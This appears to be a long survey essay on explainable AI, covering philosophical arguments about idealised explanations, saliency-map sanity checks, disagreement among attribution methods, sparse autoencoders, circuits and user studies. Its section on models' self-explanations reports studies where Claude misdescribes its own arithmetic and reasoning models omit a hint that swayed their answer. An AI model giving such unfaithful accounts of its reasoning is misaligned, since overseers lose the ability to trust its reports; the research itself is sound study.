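The gas law suggests that the pattern an idealisation describes has to exist in the thing it represents, and that its users have to know roughly where the pattern stops holding. Physicists can check the law against measurements and know that it fails when a gas is dense, and textbooks warn students about this limit.

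LIME can sometimes meet the first part. Ribeiro and colleagues' explanation of the newsgroup classifier listed words such as "Posting", and a developer can delete those words and see whether the output changes. The second part is harder to meet. LIME can report how well its formula fits the altered copies, but a good overall fit doesn't show how far an applicant can change her income before the formula fails. She also seldom learns how large a neighbourhood the software used or who chose it.

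Fleisher concedes that many current uses of XAI may not rest on well-supported models. Different methods often pick out different features as important for the same output, and people can design systems that mislead some explanation methods. He successfully defends the research programme against the charge that it could *never* provide understanding, since one good idealisation is enough to refute that charge. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular method supplies good idealisations.

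Two differences between banks and gases limit Fleisher's defence of simplified explanations. First, a physicist can't replace a real gas with a simpler one, but a bank may be able to replace its network with a points system. Fleisher agrees that there is strong reason to do this where the simpler model is equally accurate, so he and Rudin disagree less about lending than the titles of their papers suggest. Second, a bank owes applicants a justification for its decisions, while nobody has to justify how a gas behaves. Fleisher says that a bank that cites low income when it refuses a loan has justified the refusal only if income really drove the decision. An engineer may learn a good deal about the model from an idealisation that fails this standard, because it may leave out the fact that decided a particular applicant's case.

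The philosopher John Zerilli defends a similar position in a 2022 article. He grants that XAI gives up completeness, and sometimes even realism, to produce explanations that people can follow, and argues that this is broadly the right approach. His argument seems to need three premises: most people couldn't follow a faithful account of everything a deep network computes, an account is no help if nobody can follow it, and a partial account can be good enough for people's purposes. Rudin would deny that developers must always choose between a complete account and one people can follow, since they can sometimes build a model whose complete account is short. Giving up realism is also a larger concession than giving up completeness, because it could allow a bank to mislead an applicant by citing a reason it didn't have, rather than just leaving out some of its reasons.

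### Watson's three challenges

In 2022 David Watson, a philosopher who also develops XAI methods, raised three problems that help show what a defence like Fleisher's still needs. The first is that explanation methods often leave unclear whether they explain the model or the world it predicts. The suppressor variable case shows how this can mislead, because age mattered to the bank's model but not to default. Whether an idealisation is good depends on what it is meant to idealise, so someone has to decide that first.

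Watson also objects that the field neglects error rates and severe tests. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Suppose the software tells the applicant with all three advantages that her guarantor secured the loan. Asking her whether this sounds plausible is a weak test, because a false explanation could easily pass. Removing the guarantor and running the model again is a more severe test. The model still approves the loan, so the explanation fails if it meant that she needed the guarantor. A method's inventors could repeat such tests on many cases and publish how often its claims fail, as the makers of medical tests do.

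Finally, he complains that researchers treat an explanation as a finished product and pay too little attention to the process of explaining. An applicant who is told that her income was too low may want to ask how much more she needed, or whether paying off a debt would have been enough instead. This affects Fleisher's defence, because he holds that she understands the refusal only if she can use what she has learned. A single bar chart may not let her do that, even if a longer exchange based on the same method would.

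### Whether interpretability is the right target

So far both sides have assumed that people need to understand the model. In a paper of 2020, Maya Krishnan denied this. Her argument is roughly:

1. People want interpretability for the sake of other aims: justifying outputs, detecting discrimination, and settling disagreements between a model and a human expert.
2. People can often achieve these aims in other ways.
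3. Nobody has made the concept of interpretability clear enough to guide research.
4. Therefore, researchers should pursue the aims directly and stop treating interpretability as the problem to be solved.

A regulator worried about discrimination, for example, can compare a model's error rates for different groups without understanding how it works.

Fleisher thinks the concept of interpretability can be repaired. He defines a model as interpretable to someone if she can understand it well enough, and leaves it to philosophers' existing work on understanding to say what that involves. This gives the term a unified meaning, but "well enough" retains most of the vagueness. Grote accepts that interpretability matters only as a means to other ends, but doubts that those ends can always be achieved without it. For example, a developer can't tell from one hospital's error rates that a model relies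 on the text on the X-rays, so she may have to look at what the model uses before she knows which test to run. Grote and Buchholz add that if several rigorous reviews of realistic studies found that interpretable models gave people no practical advantage, there would be no point in sacrificing accuracy for them. They consider the existing studies too artificial to show this.

Emily Sullivan, another philosopher, thinks critics of black boxes worry about the wrong kind of ignorance. She is concerned with whether scientists can use a model to understand the world:

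1. Scientists can gain understanding from a model without knowing how its code carries out the calculations.
2. What prevents understanding is a lack of evidence linking the model to the phenomenon.
3. Therefore, scientists should worry more about the missing evidence than about the model's complexity.

She calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*. It is low for a network that recognises skin cancer, since doctors already know that a lesion's appearance is related to the disease. It is high for a network trained to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces, because nobody had established what connection, if any, the network had found.

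The pneumonia model supports her distinction. Its readers could see that it assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, but they needed to know how the hospital had treated those patients, and a clearer model would not have helped.

Critics can deny that the two kinds of ignorance are independent. To find evidence for the link, a scientist usually needs to know which features of the photographs the network responds to, which requires some knowledge of the model. Fleisher adds that even a scientist who knew exactly which features of the world a network tracks might find them too complicated to understand. Sullivan's argument is also less useful to a refused loan applicant, who may care less about the general causes of default than about whether the bank used her correct income.

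### Reliability in place of transparency

If people don't need to understand a model, they still need some reason to believe its outputs. Juan Manuel Durán has developed a theory called *computational reliabilism*, which he extended in 2025 from computer simulations to a wider range of algorithms. The argument can be put as follows:

1. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable algorithm produced it.
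2. People can establish that an algorithm is reliable from indicators that don't require them to trace how it reaches its outputs.
3. Therefore, a person can be justified in believing an output without knowing how the algorithm reached it.

The indicators concern how people specify, program, use and maintain an algorithm. They include formal methods, performance measures, the competence of the experts involved and the standards of the research community. In an earlier paper with Karin Jongsma, Durán listed four for medical AI: verification and validation, robustness tests, a record of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. The applicant's doctor could use such indicators to justify relying on a diagnostic network, much as she relies on a scanner even though she has forgotten the physics behind it.

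Grote objects to the premise about indicators. He thinks the list covers the right topics but is too vague to show when a medical model meets its criteria. Under the earlier paper's definition, a reliable model is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so a model that is right 55 per cent of the time could count as reliable compared with one that is right 52 per cent of the time. Doctors would need to know how accurate and robust a model has to be for a given use, and who decides.

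Another form of reliabilism holds that researchers should test medical AI as they test drugs, preferably in randomised trials that measure patients' health. Afroogh and colleagues made the same comparison with drugs, and supporters of this view add that theories about how treatments work have often misled doctors. Grote takes this argument seriously but denies that trial evidence transfers to new settings as well for AI as it does for drugs. A drug that works in one hospital usually works in another in the same city if the patients are similar, but a model may not, because the second hospital may use different cameras or label its data differently. One system for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but in Thailand poor lighting produced many photographs that it could not grade. Yoon (2021) wants interpretability to have primacy alongside empirical evidence,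 because models are beginning to make some high-risk decisions in healthcare.

A reliabilist can answer that testing in a real clinic, which is what reliabilism recommends, revealed the Thai failure. This is a fair reply, but it means that people have to re-establish reliability in each place and keep checking it. It also does not answer Creel's point that when a check reveals a fault, someone has to understand the system well enough to repair it.

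Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher of science, raises a different worry. In 2024 she argued that there is no satisfactory account of how scientists should depend on opaque AI:

1. Modern science relies on trust, because scientists can't check all of their colleagues' work.
2. Trust, as opposed to mere reliance, is appropriate only towards someone who can be held accountable.
3. Scientists now depend on AI systems whose workings nobody can fully know, and these systems can't be held accountable.
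4. Therefore, existing accounts of trust in science don't cover AI.

Koskinen rejects the reply that scientists can trust the developers. Koskinen argues that developers can't take responsibility for how a system reaches its results if they don't know this themselves, and that XAI can't supply the missing reasons.

Uwe Peters denied both claims in a reply published the same year. He thinks developers can be responsible for an opaque system, and that XAI can provide reasons that scientists can discuss in public. He adds that any conclusion drawn from evidence could be wrong, even one reached without computers, so requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system may be too demanding. Peters seems right about responsibility for a system's general performance. A developer who claims that a network misreads 3 per cent of images can test it and answer for the claim if it proves false. It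 is less clear that she can answer for a particular misreading when she can't say what caused it. His claim about XAI also depends on its explanations being accurate enough to serve as reasons, and his point about uncertainty doesn't show that they are.

### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

Nobody scans a loan officer's brain before accepting her reasons for refusing an applicant. In 2019 Zerilli and several colleagues used this kind of comparison to argue that critics of algorithms apply a double standard:

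1. People's decisions are also opaque, because nobody can give a full account of the processes in the brain that produce them.
2. People nevertheless accept ordinary reasons as adequate explanations of human decisions.
3. Different standards for people and machines would need a justification, and there is none.
4. Therefore, explanations of algorithms need only be as detailed as the reasons people give.

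Rudin's demand for a model that is open to inspection at every step would then be excessive, since no loan officer could meet it.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that a different standard for technical systems than for people is justified. As Grote summarises their reply, malfunctions in technical systems result from people's poor design choices, and investigators have to be able to examine the technical details to correct them. The bank chose the training data and the quantity that the network optimised, whereas nobody designed the loan officer's brain. An applicant can reasonably ask for more information about the network because the bank could have built it differently.

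Peters, who defended trust in opaque AI against Koskinen, also finds a difference between people and machines. In an earlier paper, he argued that giving a reason often changes how a person behaves afterwards. A loan officer who tells an applicant that she refuses anyone with large debts gives others a standard to hold her to, so she has a motive to apply it to the next applicant. Her stated reason becomes a better guide to her decisions partly because she stated it. A post hoc explanation of a network does not change the network's weights, so an inaccurate explanation stays inaccurate.

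Peters argues only that giving reasons sometimes makes people more predictable and that post hoc explanations have no comparable effect. This doesn't show that people's reasons are generally accurate. The loan officer may be mistaken about her motives and may go on refusing applicants because of their accents while citing their debts. A bank could imitate the effect by testing its network against the reasons the bank gives applicants and retraining the network when the two don't match. It wouldn't need to do this with an inherently interpretable model, because the stated rule would already be the one used to make the decision.

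## Experiments on whether explanation methods describe the model

If a bank's network uses only three yes/no features, the bank can check whether the reasons it gives applicants are true of the network by running all eight combinations. Researchers have no comparable way to check explanations of a network that reads X-rays or text, so they look for signs that an explanation is true. A true explanation should change when the network changes, and it should correctly predict what happens when someone alters the input or part of the network.

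### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and reaching the input in 17 steps. At each step they made a new heatmap of the same photograph and compared it with the original. If a heatmap describes what the network learned, it should change as more of the trained weights are replaced.

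Two methods passed, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. The plain gradient is the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel, while Grad-CAM scores coarse regions using the activity in a late layer. Guided Backprop works like the gradient but discards negative values during the backward pass through the network. The heatmaps from Guided Backprop, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random.

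In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained small networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits, so it can only guess at new ones. Yet its Integrated Gradients heatmaps still followed the shape of the digit, and an analyst could have mistaken them for those of a network trained on the correct labels.

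The reason lies in how some methods calculate their scores. They multiply the slope at each pixel by the pixel's brightness, or do something close to it. Here are four pixels of an image with a black background:

| | Pixel 1 (blank) | Pixel 2 (blank) | Pixel 3 (ink) | Pixel 4 (ink) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Slope, trained network | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Score, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.16 |
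| Slope, random network | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Score, random network | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.24 |

The slopes are unrelated, but if the signs are ignored, the two sets of scores look much the same, with zero on the blank pixels, a high score on pixel 3 and a lower one on pixel 4. The same thing happened when Inception v3 processed a photograph of a bird. With the signs included, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.) The heatmaps stayed similar when the signs were ignored, and the bird was still recognisable after several more steps.

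This weakens Zednik's argument from the heatmap that looked like a handwritten 2. He was discussing LRP, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one version of LRP equals slope times brightness in some networks.

Zero is the right score for Integrated Gradients to give a blank pixel. The baseline is usually an all-black image, and a pixel that is black in both images can't have contributed to the difference between the network's outputs. But this means that the outline of the digit in the heatmap comes from the image and the baseline, so we can learn about the network only from the sizes and signs of the scores inside the outline.

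Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to that output. These heatmaps score every pixel, yet some of them leave out nearly everything the network learned. The omission therefore doesn't come from having to keep the explanation short, which is the cause the reduction assumption would lead us to expect.

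### What the randomisation test can show

Failing the test shows that a method can ignore a network's weights, but not that it does so for every task. In most photographs, the object that determines the label is also the most conspicuous, so a correct heatmap may look much like one that only marks conspicuous objects. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the label, and its heatmaps differed from those for a random network.

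Passing the randomisation test also proves little. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that uninformative heatmaps made of noise score very well, because the test rewards heatmaps that change and noise is different every time. They also pointed out that randomising the top layers leaves the activity in the lower layers untouched. A very active unit in a lower layer will probably still have a strong effect on the output, whatever the random weights above it, so an accurate explanation should keep some of its structure after randomisation.

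The result of such a test can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in heatmap. After its developers randomised all its weights, the new heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, where 1 means that the scores in both have the same proportions. But the rank correlation between the two was negative, and their top tenths of image patches overlapped by 10.9 per cent, about as much as chance would produce. Smooth maps with no negative scores all have high cosine similarity to one another, so a developer who reported only that measure would have wrongly concluded that the heatmap hardly depends on the weights, when it depends on them heavily.

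Results from one network also don't carry over to the next. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease detection, randomised a network's output layer and the block before it. The heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, against 0.37 for Grad-CAM, although SmoothGrad's heatmaps had changed substantially in one of Adebayo and colleagues' tests. In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), Integrated Gradients did fairly well on a global weather model despite its earlier poor results. Developers therefore have to run the test on their own networks. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) similarly argues that stability depends on the combination of method and model.

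*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) helps to show where the information gets lost. It treats LRP and similar methods as tracing many paths from the output back to the pixels, and compares the paths as well as the finished heatmaps. Randomising a whole image network made its paths about as different from the original ones as the paths of two unrelated random networks are from each other. But the heatmap from one version of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original heatmap. The calculation depended on the weights, but adding up the paths into one score per pixel hid much of that dependence. This doesn't make the heatmap more informative for a doctor, who sees only the finished picture.

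Other researchers check whether heatmaps highlight the right place. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) applied five methods to 11 networks and compared the heatmaps with outlines of animals in photographs and of disease in X-rays. If an outline contained 700 pixels, they counted how many of the heatmap's 700 highest-scoring pixels lay inside it. In X-rays of collapsed lungs, the outlines covered 1.4 per cent of the image on average, so a random ranking would score about 1.4 per cent. The heatmaps scored between 0.9 and 3.3 per cent, although most of the networks detected the condition fairly well.

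These scores may be low because the heatmaps misdescribe the networks, or because they correctly show that the networks rely on something outside the outline, like the printed text in Grote's Covid-19 example. Comparing the heatmaps with the outlines can't distinguish these explanations, because the outlines record where the disease is, not what the network used. Using larger networks didn't help much, as the largest network of its type scored significantly best in only 11 of 90 comparisons.

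### How far attribution methods disagree

When two methods score the same features differently for the same output, a user may suspect that at least one is wrong. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often met such disagreements. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal that differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against the refusal.

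The data scientists cared less about the exact scores than about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose one method ranks an applicant's top three features as income, debt and age, and another as income, age and debt. Both lists contain the same three features, so their *feature agreement* is 1. Only income has the same position in both, so their *rank agreement* is 1/3. If income raised the applicant's risk according to one method and lowered it according to the other, their *signed rank agreement* is 0.

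Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four data sets. For a neural network trained on seven features of the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning their rankings were closer to opposite than to identical. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same large patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

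They also showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Many of these conflicts may not be errors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods compute the same quantity, with the same baseline and the same way of altering the input. So the loan applicant's guarantor could score both 2/3 and zero without any mistake. Even the conflict over the bankruptcy might have been harmless, since a slope can have the opposite sign from a score measured against a baseline. But the data scientist's software apparently didn't make clear what each score measured.

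Newer studies of loan data find milder conflicts. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features overall but ranked features differently. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, came eleventh in SHAP's ranking. The study warns against averaging the two rankings, because the result would reflect how the software rescaled the scores rather than any consensus.

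The same study gives a rough measure of how much a short explanation leaves out. Its software passes the four highest-scoring features to a language model, which writes the explanation. The top five features account for only 67.4 per cent of the total score, so an explanation based on four omits about a third or more. This matters to an applicant who could have corrected the sixth feature on the list, for example, because the explanation will not mention it.

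Even the way a bank stores its data can change the scores. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouped age, a continuous feature, into bands and kept the type of classifier the same. In 45 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the set-up, SHAP's score for age shifted by a large amount although the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of features barely changed. A bank could therefore safely tell an applicant that age ranked third among her features, but it should be wary of telling her how many points age had taken off her score.

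Changing the type of model has a similar effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP can score features differently for models whose predictions agree. SHAP runs the models on altered records, and models that agree on all the real records can differ on the altered ones. For the relevance assumption, this means that a feature's importance is relative to a particular model, and that asking which features "really" mattered to a refusal makes sense only for a specified model and comparison.

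### From single units to features

Feature scores describe how the inputs relate to the output and leave out the steps between. To learn how a network reaches its answer, an engineer has to look inside it, and the obvious place to start is a single unit. Some units correspond to things people recognise, like the ones for trees that Bau and colleagues switched off, but many don't. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. An engineer who switches this unit off can learn that it matters, but not which of the three things mattered.

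The leading explanation is *superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has units if each feature is a pattern of activity across several units. Suppose two units have to represent three kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 1 | 0 |
| DNA sequences | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Hebrew | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 changes for all three kinds, so its activity alone doesn't identify any of them reliably, but the pattern across units does. To test for legal language, we multiply each unit's activity by its value in the legal pattern, add the results and replace a negative total with zero. This gives 1 for legal language and 0 for the other two. The method works well as long as few features are present at once. If a legal document contains Hebrew, the two patterns add up to 0.5 and −0.87, and the tests for legal language and Hebrew each give about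 0.5 instead of 1.

In a real network nobody knows the patterns in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that searches for them in recorded activity. It converts the activity x into a longer list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Df + c.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activity. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each text with a few of them. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used an autoencoder to describe the activity of 512 units in a small language model with more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA, legal language and Hebrew. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and can then test whether the name predicts which new texts will activate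 it.

Researchers can also intervene in the model. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed that feature far above its usual level, the model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects. This shows that the feature can influence the output, but not that it has much to do with what the model writes when the feature is at its normal level.

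### Negative results for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a surrogate for part of a network, and it raises some of the same difficulties as LIME. The features it finds depend on λ and the length of the list, which the researcher chooses, and also on the random starting values. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B and the same data, varying only the starting values. Two such runs shared only about 30 per cent of their features. If the features were simply the network's own parts, we would expect two runs to share more of them.

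That year, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied randomisation to autoencoders. They trained some on language models with random weights, and an automated procedure for naming and testing features rated the results about as interpretable as features from trained models. The text itself has structure, and a random network preserves some of it. A feature that responds only to Hebrew may therefore reflect Hebrew's separate alphabet rather than anything the model learned. As with the heatmaps, the fact that people can make sense of a result is weak evidence that it describes what the network learned.

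Other teams tested whether the features were useful. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used them to classify text in 113 data sets, under difficult conditions such as scarce examples or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods that use the network's activity directly. A team at Google DeepMind got similar results when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and announced in March 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

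Kenny Peng and colleagues replied that these tests involve detecting known categories, such as harmful intent, and that autoencoders may be better at revealing unknown ones. This is a reasonable defence of using autoencoders for discovery. It also makes independent checks more important, because a previously unknown category has no correct labels.

### Circuits and attribution graphs

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even a correct list of active features doesn't explain how the network combines them. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers can switch off everything outside it and check whether the behaviour continues, or alter a component inside it and check whether the output changes as it should if the proposed circuit is correct.

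An *attribution graph* is a diagram of this kind for one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues drew such graphs for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first built a replacement model, in which features like those of a sparse autoencoder stand in for many of the original units. For each prompt, they added a correction for what the features did not reproduce and held fixed which words the model draws on at each point. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's strength multiplied by a weight. They drew the features as points and the effects as arrows, and deleted the arrows that contributed little.

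In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, the model appears to take two steps: features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for the word "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the two steps, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of features for California, taken from another prompt. The original model then produced "Sacramento". The swap should have made no difference if the Texas features had been active without contributing to the answer, a possibility that diagnostic classifiers can't rule out.

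Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful cases capture only a small part of what the model does. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and the cases they published are the ones that worked. In a companion paper on a smaller model, the replacement without corrections produced the same next word as the original only about half the time, whereas Rudin objected even to surrogates that match 90 per cent of the time. The corrections make the match exact for a given prompt, but nobody can interpret them, so part of the explanation remains a black box. The method also holds fixed which words the model draws on, so the graph can't explain why the model drew on them.

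The results for the reduction assumption are mixed. Researchers have found short accounts of some computations in a large model, and these accounts passed tests that could have refuted them, but the method didn't produce one for most prompts. The results support the relevance assumption more strongly for engineers than for applicants. A regulator who suspected that a bank's model had inferred birthplace from other features could look for the inferred category and change it, but this wouldn't tell a refused applicant whether the bank had typed her income correctly, which she would still need to know.

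### Several circuits for one behaviour

An intervention can show that a circuit can produce a behaviour without showing that it is the only circuit that can. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on networks so small that researchers could list and test every candidate explanation. Several circuits each reproduced the network's behaviour without errors. A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations, and in tests that swapped the network's internal states, several incompatible algorithms could each match those states perfectly.

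For example, suppose a network has two separate parts that each compute the bank's whole three-condition rule, and it approves an applicant if either part does. A researcher who deletes either part and keeps the other will find a circuit that makes no errors. If she switches off one part at a time, the network's decisions stay the same, and she may conclude that neither part matters. The interpretation is uncertain too, because a unit that becomes active for exactly the approved applicants fits both a points system and a decision tree.

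We can't infer from tiny networks how common this is in large ones, which may have to meet so many demands that fewer explanations fit. But results from large models are unstable in a related way. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which a standard method for finding circuits gave markedly different results when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. Swapping or adding a few examples of a concept can have the same effect. A circuit may also look faithful on the prompts used to find it but fail on new ones.

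Having several explanations doesn't matter to an engineer who wants to stop a behaviour, because she can use any circuit that lets her stop it and check whether she has succeeded. It matters more to someone who wants to know what the network will do in a new situation, because circuits that agree on the tested prompts may give different predictions there. The relevance assumption requires identifiable elements, but in these cases the tests identify several sets of elements and don't show which set to choose.

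### Explanations that language models give of themselves

Instead of using a separate explanation method, a user can ask a language model why it gave its answer. The reply will usually be fluent and easy to follow, but the same network generates it. That network learned to write explanations largely from text by people, so the reply may describe how a person would have done the task.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with an attribution graph of the computation. The graph shows two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that works out that it must end in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This correctly explains why the answer is 95, but the graph contains no sign that the model carried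 a 1.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text might be more reliable because the model can use it to reach the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. If the model switched to that option when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. The texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space was not the reason for the omission.

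The test is unusually clear because the researchers added the hint themselves and so know one thing that influenced the answer. It can show that an explanation leaves out the hint, but a mention of the hint doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is accurate. The hints also let the models answer without working anything out. When a model can solve a hard problem only by writing down the steps, the text probably has to include more of what led to the answer. Both models date from early 2025, and later ones may do better or worse.

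More recently, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding which of a model's internal states it can put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. As *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains, the lens measures how an internal activation affects what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues report that the model can describe these representations and use them flexibly in reasoning, while most of its processing happens outside them.

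The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed that theory, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They wrote while the research was still under way, and Gurnee and colleagues changed their report partly in response to the two neuroscientists' questions. *J-Space*, an independent account, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work does not settle whether Claude has any subjective experience.

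The division between the two kinds of processing matters to a user who wants to know why a model gave its answer, whether or not the model has experiences. If the division is correct, a model's account of itself can at best cover the part it can put into words, and better training in honesty would not add the rest. The two paths in the addition example may belong to the rest, though nobody seems to have checked this with the lens. Like the feature scores, the lens can miss an activation that pushes the model towards a word in some contexts and away from it in others, because the average effect can be near zero even when the activation affected the answer the user asked about.

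## Experiments on whether explanations help people

When Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by the school method, it described its own computation falsely, but a pupil could still learn addition from the description. A feature score can also be correct without helping its reader. Finding out whether explanations help people therefore requires experiments with people, even when we know whether the explanations are true of the model.

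Help can also mean several things. Suppose a loan officer sees the model's estimate for each applicant together with an explanation. Researchers could measure four outcomes:

| Outcome | What researchers measure | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Her rating of how clear or useful the explanation is | She may like a false explanation |
| Prediction | Whether she can guess the model's estimate for a new applicant | She may predict a bad estimate correctly and then accept it |
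| Reliance | Whether she follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong | If the model is usually right, following it blindly looks like good judgement |
| Decisions | Whether she makes better lending decisions | The estimate may have helped her, and the explanation added nothing |

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a report from DARPA's programme, proposes that explanations should improve a user's *mental model* (what she knows about the system) and her performance, and that these improvements should then produce appropriate trust. An experiment that measures only one of these effects can't show whether the others occur.

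### How many papers test explanations on people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* gives the lowest estimate, 0.7 per cent. The researchers worked with a librarian to search titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers that mention explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people scored each of the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found some kind of test with people in 128.

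Ashley Suh, who led the work, says in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* that the team had expected 30 or 40 per cent. The search explains part of the gap. It looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before one of a few words such as "experiment", "test" or "evaluation". "Study" was not among them, so an abstract that mentions only a "user study" doesn't count. Judging by their abstracts, the search would have missed *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports experiments with 3,800 people, and *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which reports on 1,626 people.

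Suh and her co-authors reply that even if they had undercounted tenfold, the share would be only 7 per cent. They also cite a survey of leading AI conferences, which found that one paper in five had tested its method with users. That figure is closer to Moshkovitz and colleagues' figure, and both describe work at such conferences better than 0.7 per cent does. By all of these estimates, most papers don't test their explanations on people.

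Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others used students in place of the pilots or doctors the method was meant for. Many measured at best whether participants liked the method, because they asked only whether participants found it explainable or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

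### How DARPA tested its systems

DARPA required more than this. Gunning and Aha describe how the Naval Research Laboratory, as the programme's independent evaluator, prepared a common framework for the 11 development teams. Each team chose its own test problem, trained a system for it, and ran experiments under four conditions:

- The system explains every recommendation or action.
- The same system gives no explanations.
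- The system gives partial explanations, so that researchers can see which features of them matter.
- Participants use a standard system that can't explain itself.

The design separates two effects that are easy to confuse. Testing the system with and without its explanations shows what they add for the user. Comparing the version without explanations to the standard system shows whether the team had to accept a worse model to make it explainable.

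But people worked with an AI in all four conditions, and no condition replaced the explanation with something simpler, such as a confidence score. Letting the teams choose their own problems also made their results hard to combine and allowed a team to choose a task that suited its method.

### What DARPA found

In the 2021 slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, DARPA's Matt Turek puts the number of participants at 12,700. About 10,800 of them did an experiment unsupervised, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900.

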